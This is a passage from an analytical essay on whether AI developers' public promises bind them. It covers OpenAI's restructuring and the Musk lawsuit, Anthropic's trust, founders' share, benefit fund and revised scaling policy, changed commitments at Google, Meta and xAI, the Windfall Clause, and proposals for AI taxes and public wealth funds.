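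OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. The 2015 announcement supports this, since it described OpenAI as a nonprofit without saying it would always be one. But donors could have given money on the understanding that it would serve a charitable purpose.

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his federal complaint of August 2024 was timely only if the claim arose after August 2021. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the profit cap. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business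 in 2019.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lawyer called the result "substantive", saying it showed that Musk had waited to sue until he wanted to hurt a competitor. The result did not establish whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

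A short deadline for suing is a serious problem when an organisation changes its promise in small steps. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in control and would receive all profits above the cap. In the jury's view, the deadline had passed by the time the cap was in doubt. A donor may therefore have to sue before the worst damage has happened, when damage is still hard to prove.

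Few other people could have brought the case, since a charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue and most donors couldn't afford a three-week trial against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk could afford it, but he was a competitor, so OpenAI could easily question his motives. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has ten years to bring such a claim rather than three. He declined to join Musk's lawsuit in 2025 and instead negotiated the conditions on the recapitalisation.

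Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that a week later his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case about competition law. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the claim arose was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if Musk won the appeal, the ruling would be about whether he sued in time, and another trial would probably have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

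## Promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance that purpose against profit, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. The founders did not put a charity in charge, so no attorney general has the power over Anthropic's structure that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had over OpenAI's.

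Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The new shareholders got almost no say in how Anthropic behaves, because a trust and the founders choose the directors.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

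The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, which pays nothing but lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of the four seats needs a further approval. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect more directors over time. Anthropic kept that promise, and the trust has had the right to elect a majority since February 2026. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. With three directors on each side, the trust's choices could not outvote the others.

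The trustees appoint their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic was putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. The four in office in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its main power is to replace directors,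 who can then replace managers.

It has been unclear for years who can end the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the charter, found that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers without the trust's consent. Both can be right, because the power to dissolve the trust could be in the trust's own agreement, which loops notes was not public. That power is the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter approve of.

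The public offering changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can now do so. Anthropic created a class of shares for employees that carries no economic rights and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), votes "only on certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as tie-breaker votes. The arrangement protects the trust from outside investors but leaves it dependent on the people it supervises. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

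### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold another special share, which gives them 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the share. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

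New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, hold shares with no general vote. They and other suppliers have influence through contracts instead. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, almost all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic needs a great deal of revenue to meet these commitments, even if no investor can vote out its directors.

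Anthropic justified the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the public would have to rely on the character of seven people who are about to become extremely rich. The arrangement for their departure is more reassuring. Once their share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company. The founders can help to overrule the trust while they stay, but a successor would have to answer to it.

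### A fifth of the company

In October 2026 Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. That total combines the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their shares, a programme that matches employees' donations, and a new Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares. Anthropic did not say how much each part contributes, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), but the filing allows an estimate. The seven founders own about 240 million shares each, or about 10% of the roughly 17 billion total, so their pledges come to about 8% of the company. Subtracting that and the fund's 5% from the 20% leaves about 7% for employees' pledges and the company's match.

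The founders' pledge is a stated intention from when they founded the company, and Anthropic's announcement included no deadline or recipient. At the offering price, 80% of a founder's shares would be worth about $16 billion, or $112 billion for all seven. Unlike most signers of the Giving Pledge, they can give this away without losing control, because their special share keeps its votes however little stock they own. This removes one common reason for delay. American law also requires directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of shares within two business days, so outsiders can see whether at least some of the founders are giving.

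About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the employee programme, and the company has already recorded $541 million of matching expenses for 2025.

The fund is harder to classify. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) made the 5% contribution subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, the company said in its filing that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the filing. The shares went to a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls them. Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away until it approves another governance structure, and the fund may donate or sell its shares. Anthropic promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving, but Token Runner notes that it did not repeat this promise in the filing. Three days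 after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not named the fund's overseers or recipients.

Anthropic said it chose this form for flexibility. The fund resembles the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, though it has a somewhat better safeguard because the trust elects most of the board that controls the fund. But an owner can usually take back its subsidiary's assets, and no charity has a claim on the shares yet.

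The board may also issue the fund new shares, up to 2% of those outstanding, each time Anthropic's share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the $83 offering price. The first two milestones are $124.50 and $186.75. The price must have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days.

If the share price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones. If the board then made every grant in full, the fund would own about 14% of Anthropic, worth more than $2 trillion. If it made none, the fund would have only its original shares, worth about $0.7 trillion. Like OpenAI's abandoned profit cap, the formula is designed to give the public a larger share if the company becomes enormously valuable. Unlike the cap, these grants are at the board's discretion, so well over a trillion dollars would depend on what the directors at the time wanted to do.

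| Arrangement | What had happened by late November 2026 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's right to elect four directors | Share issued, with rights in the charter | The trustees, though founders and employees together can overrule them |
| Founders' 50.1% vote | Share issued, with rights in the charter | The seven founders |
| Founders' 80% pledge | A statement | Each founder |
| Matching of employees' donations | A running programme | The company and participating employees |
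| Public Benefit Fund, first 5% | Transferred, but to Anthropic's own subsidiary | Anthropic's board |
| Further grants of up to 2% | A statement of what the board may do | Anthropic's board |

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic published it in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. In Anthropic's words, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind. A critic cited in the same paper recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the sirens safely.

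Anthropic's policy was a public plan with a clear trigger, and breaking it would have embarrassed the company. But the policy did not fully bind Anthropic, because the board could rewrite it after consulting the trust and outsiders had no right to enforce it.

The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model required them. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, but made it just before the old standard would have applied.

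Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and regular reports on its models' risks. Time reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development if, in its own judgment, it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

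Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The science of testing models had not produced the clear thresholds that Anthropic hoped for in 2023, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had done little to turn such policies into rules for everyone. The security required for the most dangerous models might be beyond any company without government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

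Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read a draft and told the magazine that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with what models could do. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting, but worried that with no fixed threshold, the danger might grow gradually and never trigger a warning.

The argument about competitors is serious, because if a pause by one company only changes who is ahead, keeping the promise could harm the people it was meant to protect. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise knowing that they might not follow. By 2026 the company had already gained much of what it could from the promise, which had helped it attract staff who cared about safety, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies. Anthropic would also have given up far more by pausing in 2026 than in 2023. Time inconsistency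 would look like this from outside, although an honest change of mind would look much the same.

A closer substitute for the old promise would have been a firm offer to pause if named competitors also paused, with an outside body to judge whether they had. Anthropic would have lost little by making this offer if the others refused. It offered less in its October filing. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept evaluators embedded in its offices, but will take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

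Anthropic kept another promise in the same week that it dropped this one, by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. The refusal also won Anthropic admirers and customers, but the company could not have been sure of that beforehand. The refusal is better evidence than anything in the safety policy that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, though it is weaker evidence about whether the company would give up its place in the race.

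### Whether an open change is better

Anthropic's defenders argue that openly revising a promise is better than quietly breaking it. A company that cannot admit a rule has stopped working may keep the rule but distort its assessments, for example by finding that every new model falls just below the threshold. That would deceive the public, whereas employees, customers and legislators can learn from a published change that they need another safeguard. Companies that expect punishment for every revision may also stop making specific promises.

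This defence is right about honesty, but it does less to show that the original promise was good evidence of later conduct. Someone who turned down another job to join Anthropic in 2023 because it had promised to pause could not undo that choice when the company explained itself in 2026. If a company may change a promise whenever it publishes its reasons, observers should treat the promise as a description of current plans. They can still learn from how the company makes changes. A company that gives notice well before the old rule would apply, and lets people who don't benefit from the change judge it, deserves more credit than one that loosens a standard a week before a product launch.

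### Google and DeepMind

Google changed its promise on weapons less openly. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. That June the company published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It let the Maven contract expire in 2019, as it had told employees it would.

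In February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Their post did not plainly state that Google had removed the prohibitions. It replaced specific limits with a general aim, though many people find its argument about democracies persuasive. The employees who had won the limits were also in a weaker position by then. In April 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with Israel.

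Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the board's membership, and the board did little. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The founders' best chance to get enforceable independence was before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell.

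DeepMind did keep a smaller promise. In May 2024 it described AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, without releasing the code. After scientists complained, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so that November. The promise had a deadline, was easy to check and excluded commercial use, and DeepMind still wanted those scientists' good opinion.

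### Meta's open models

In July 2024, when Meta released its largest Llama model for anyone to download, Mark Zuckerberg published an argument for open-source AI and wrote that Meta was committed to it. He argued that this suited the company because it did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue, and because it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

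Meta released additional open models in April 2025. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, but did not let the public download it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Zuckerberg had left himself room to change course. He told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models openly if a change in their abilities made release irresponsible. His reasons for open release were more useful to an observer than his stated commitment, because they showed what had to stay true for the policy to last. Once Meta had spent enough to want a lead over its rivals, it had less reason to give away its best model. People who had already downloaded Llama could keep using it.

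### xAI's public benefit status

In March 2023 Elon Musk started xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 the company had given up that status. It did not announce the change or give a public reason for it, and the public learned of it from CNBC in August 2025. During the same period Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

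xAI's benefit corporation status had lasted little more than a year, and the owners could end it themselves, so it probably had little influence on the company's conduct. Anthropic has a more elaborate legal structure, which did not prevent the change to its safety policy. Google and Meta revised their promises as ordinary companies. These four cases can't show that legal structure makes no difference, since nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without its trust.

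Musk kept his promises to release some older models. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) within days of his announcement in March 2024, and those of Grok-2 in August 2025. xAI was slower to keep a promise about safety. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but it did not publish that version until August.

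### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored every company that signed a set of eight voluntary commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, and nine more joined later. xAI was not among them. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, labelling AI-generated content and reporting what models can and cannot do.

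The researchers broke each commitment into specific criteria and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores measure how far outsiders could confirm that companies had kept their promises, which is what a member of the public needs to know. They don't show whether a company actually kept its word. One that scored zero for securing its models may have protected them well and published nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The scores also cover only the listed promises, and so leave out others such as OpenAI's to its superalignment team.

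The study also can't show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Some companies were testing their models before they signed, and all had commercial reasons to prevent theft. Comparing them with similar companies that never signed would help, but few were left because the White House had recruited most of the leading American developers.

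## What would make an AI benefit-sharing promise binding

OpenAI needed clearance from two state attorneys general to restructure, but the people its profit cap was meant to benefit had no right to stop it from dropping the cap. A Windfall Clause would give outsiders an enforceable right to part of the profits before anyone knows which company will win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2014, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the details in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would sign a contract with a distributor, such as a charity, promising to hand over a rising share of its profits if they became enormous. The rates below are illustrative and work like tax brackets.

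| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. The 20% rate starts when profit reaches 1% of world output, which today would be about $1.2 trillion a year, given world output of roughly $120 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned that large a share.

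No AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI, which helped to fund the 2020 report, came closest with its cap.

### Why directors could sign

Directors of a Delaware company may give its money away only if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. Courts have used the limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. A company at the top of the clause's scale would owe far more than that. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been an absurd payment from a company valued at $100 million earlier in 2005, but they were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them.

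Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments would be worth about $65 billion in 2019 if they were certain, so a 1% chance of owing them would have an expected cost of about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return for accepting the obligation, the company might recruit more easily and face less risk of heavy taxes or nationalisation.

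The expected cost rises quickly as winning becomes more likely and closer. With a 10% chance of winning and payments starting in 15 years, the same method gives about $100 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation might still be able to justify that, since Anthropic has put shares worth about $70 billion into its Public Benefit Fund. But a company that expects to win has much more to lose by signing, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the chance to get signatures may not last.

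They also call signing a costly signal of good intentions, which is in tension with their legal argument. If signing is cheap enough for cautious directors to approve, it is also cheap for a company that doesn't care about sharing and doubts it will win. An early signature would therefore be weak evidence of the signer's character. It could still be very useful, because a binding contract would oblige the company to share whatever its character.

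### What a court could do

A company that owed a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might threaten judges, bribe lawmakers or win every case. They suggest giving the distributor shares in the company, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and letting the distributor use the company's own AI in court. These measures might work against a company that is merely very rich, but they would do little against one that could ignore a court order, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

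John Bridge, then a law student, argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that a developer could break the contract before the profits arrive, for example by selling its most promising technology. This could happen even if the courts were strong and the company was ordinary. English courts generally value a loss at the date of the breach and ignore gains that were only "remote speculation". The distributor would have to persuade a judge that the technology was about to earn more than 1% of world output, which might sound implausible beforehand. If the distributor had a one-in-five chance of winning the full $488 billion, breaking the contract would cost the developer about $98 billion on average, plus legal fees.

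A court can sometimes order a company to carry out its contract instead of paying damages. But English courts won't do so if the company received nothing in return for its promise, or if the order would force it to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. The developer could therefore rule out the remedy the distributor most needed by selling the technology to such a buyer.

Bridge recommends that the distributor give something in return, that a panel of experts decide the damages, and that the developer promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to deliver something that nobody can buy elsewhere. He doesn't think any of these measures is foolproof. His analysis covers only English law, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities. Enforcement is also much less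 of a problem once the company has made the profits, because the distributor can then claim a definite debt.

The contract must also prevent the distributor from releasing the company from its promise. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause that the two companies could drop before it took effect because they needed nobody else's consent. If the distributor were a small charity that depended on the company's goodwill, it might agree to a similar change.

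### Moving the profits

A company could try to avoid paying by shifting its profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole group. They also argue that selling the technology would not help the owners avoid paying, because the sale price would count as profit. That works if the company sells at full value for cash. Bridge describes a sale in which a major shareholder knows that a business unit is close to a breakthrough but other investors do not. The company sells the unit cheaply in exchange for the buyer's shares and passes those shares to its own shareholders. The shareholders still own part of the technology, but the clause no longer covers it.

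A company could also avoid paying by spending everything it earns on more computing power. It would then have no profit and owe nothing, however dominant it became. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's market value instead, because managers can't easily lower that without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, but it could pay in shares.

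### Whether the clause would calm a race

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit managers. Profits normally belong to shareholders, but if managers could influence where a trillion-dollar donation went, they would gain more power by winning the AI race. An independent distributor would largely solve this problem, but managers would then have less reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies influence the spending to encourage them to sign.

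Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use a mathematical model to argue that a windfall clause could make a race safer. In the model, companies give up safety to gain speed, and a disaster destroys the whole prize. They take that risk partly because they hate to see a rival win. If the winner must give much of the prize to causes that all the companies value, losing is less painful and they have less reason to sacrifice safety.

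Suppose each company thinks a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is then its lead divided by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 40%, so the race is worth 0.4 of the prize to the leader. Suppose also that each company values a donated dollar at 60 cents, and all of them pledge 71% of the prize. The leader can then be completely safe. It keeps 29% of the prize and values the donated 71% as much as keeping about 43%, so the race is worth about 0.71 of the prize to it.

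Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no company puts itself at a disadvantage by signing alone. They find that companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead.

The exception is a company with a large lead. Suppose the companies in the example had pledged the entire prize at the start, which would make winning worth 0.6. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would stay, because without the clause it would expect only 0.4. But a leader with a lead of 0.45 would expect 0.9 without the clause, so it would want to leave. The model also ends when somebody wins and assumes that the winner pays, so it helps explain why companies might want to be bound, but not how to bind them.

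Requiring everyone to sign also gives every competitor a veto. If the clause instead binds each company as it signs, it may attract only companies already willing to share, and investors may prefer their rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares that rank below those sold to new investors. That would make it easier for signers to raise money, but it wouldn't bind a winner that never signed.

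### Shares transferred now

A company that gives away shares today avoids most of these difficulties. The recipient doesn't have to prove that a windfall is coming and can sell the shares even if the company reports no profit.

Shares can also be more generous. In the 2060 example, the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 22.5% would entitle it to $1.1 trillion of the profits before tax, more than twice what the clause would provide. The clause would provide more than that stake only if annual profits passed about $31 trillion. For a 5% stake, like the one in Anthropic's fund, the threshold is about $3.4 trillion. These comparisons somewhat overstate the value of shares, because shareholders are paid after tax and new shares can reduce their portion. The clause's main advantage is that a company unwilling to part with shares now might accept a remote obligation.

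### Taxes and public stakes

A tax doesn't require the winner's consent. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes are often more legitimate than private contracts and may be harder to evade. But a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, and a company that has already won can spend heavily to lobby against a new one.

Some developers say they would welcome higher taxes. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a progressive tax that might specifically target AI companies. He warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version, they would get one "designed by a mob". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that in June he suggested taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a universal basic income.

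Anthropic's official plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more conditional. It proposes training grants and wage insurance if American unemployment is around 5%, and more generous unemployment insurance at around 10%. It proposes new taxes, basic income and public wealth funds only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic committed $350 million immediately to research and fellowships. The Decoder reports that the company is also willing to pay its "fair share" if AI companies make transformative profits.

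Unemployment is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a developer has gained. Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. Another survey of policy ideas from Anthropic mentions taxing the use of AI to pay for training, which would raise money even from a developer that reported no profit. Supporting a future tax with no stated rate requires almost no sacrifice, so an observer would learn more from whether a company lobbied for a bill that would tax it.

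Other proposals would make the public a shareholder. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). It would give every citizen a stake, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In June, President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). In July, Altman floated the more definite idea that leading AI companies should each give 5% of their shares to American public funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

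Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money. The suspicion about regulation is reasonable, because a government that owns shares in a company loses money when it restricts that company. But if the companies handed over shares, the public would own them whatever the motive.

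In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take ten times as much through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would come to more than $1,000 per American. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block harmful decisions. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The companies would probably challenge it in court as a seizure of property.

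### When the state breaks its word

Governments break promises too. Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, and New York took the charitable proceeds of Empire Blue Cross's conversion. Alaska, which Sanders's office cites as a model, has invested part of its oil income in a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, which cut each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the formula in the law did not oblige the legislature to pay more.

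However, Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, and politicians have not been able to spend it. An AI fund could similarly protect its shares from ordinary budget votes. Alaskans can also vote out a governor who cuts their dividend, a power OpenAI's customers don't have over its chief executive. People in other countries can't vote out either of them, so a fund for American citizens would not fulfil a promise to benefit all of humanity.

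A government that depends on the winner for its defence or revenue may not enforce anything against it. Spreading the shares among a public fund and independent charities in several countries would at least prevent any single government from giving them all back.

The table applies the five tests to the main current promises. Nolan (2025) notes that the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is meant partly to help society cope with disruption from AI, including job losses, so its timing matters as well as its size.

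| Promise | Out of the promiser's hands? | Who can amend it | Who can enforce it, and for how long | Measurable trigger? | Survives new leaders and owners? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 22.5% | Yes, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board | Nobody can simply take the shares back, though new shares can dilute them | State attorneys general, while the charity exists | None needed | Yes | Most of the Foundation's directors would have to be independent of the company |
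| OpenAI Foundation's right to extra shares | No | The company and the Foundation, as far as is known | The Foundation, whose directors mostly overlap with the company's | Yes, a rise of more than tenfold in the share price after fifteen years | Yes, unless amended | OpenAI would have to publish the full terms and need outside consent to change them |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion in grants | No | The Foundation | Nobody can enforce the amount or the pace | An amount, but no date | Depends on future directors | The Foundation would have to agree a minimum yearly payout with the attorneys general |
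| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, first 5% | No, Anthropic's own subsidiary holds the shares | Anthropic's board | Nobody outside Anthropic | None needed | Depends on future directors | Anthropic would have to give the shares irrevocably to an independent charity |
| Anthropic's further grants of up to 2% | No | Anthropic's board | Nobody | Yes, a share price, but the grants are optional | Depends on future directors | Anthropic would have to owe the grants to that charity automatically, under a contract |
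| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | No | Each founder | Nobody | No deadline | Depends on each founder's will | The founders would have to transfer the shares now or sign enforceable contracts with a date |
| Developers' support for new taxes or public stakes | No | Each developer | Nobody | Unemployment for Anthropic's plan, none for OpenAI's | No | Legislators would have to set a rate or a shareholding in law and protect any fund's principal |
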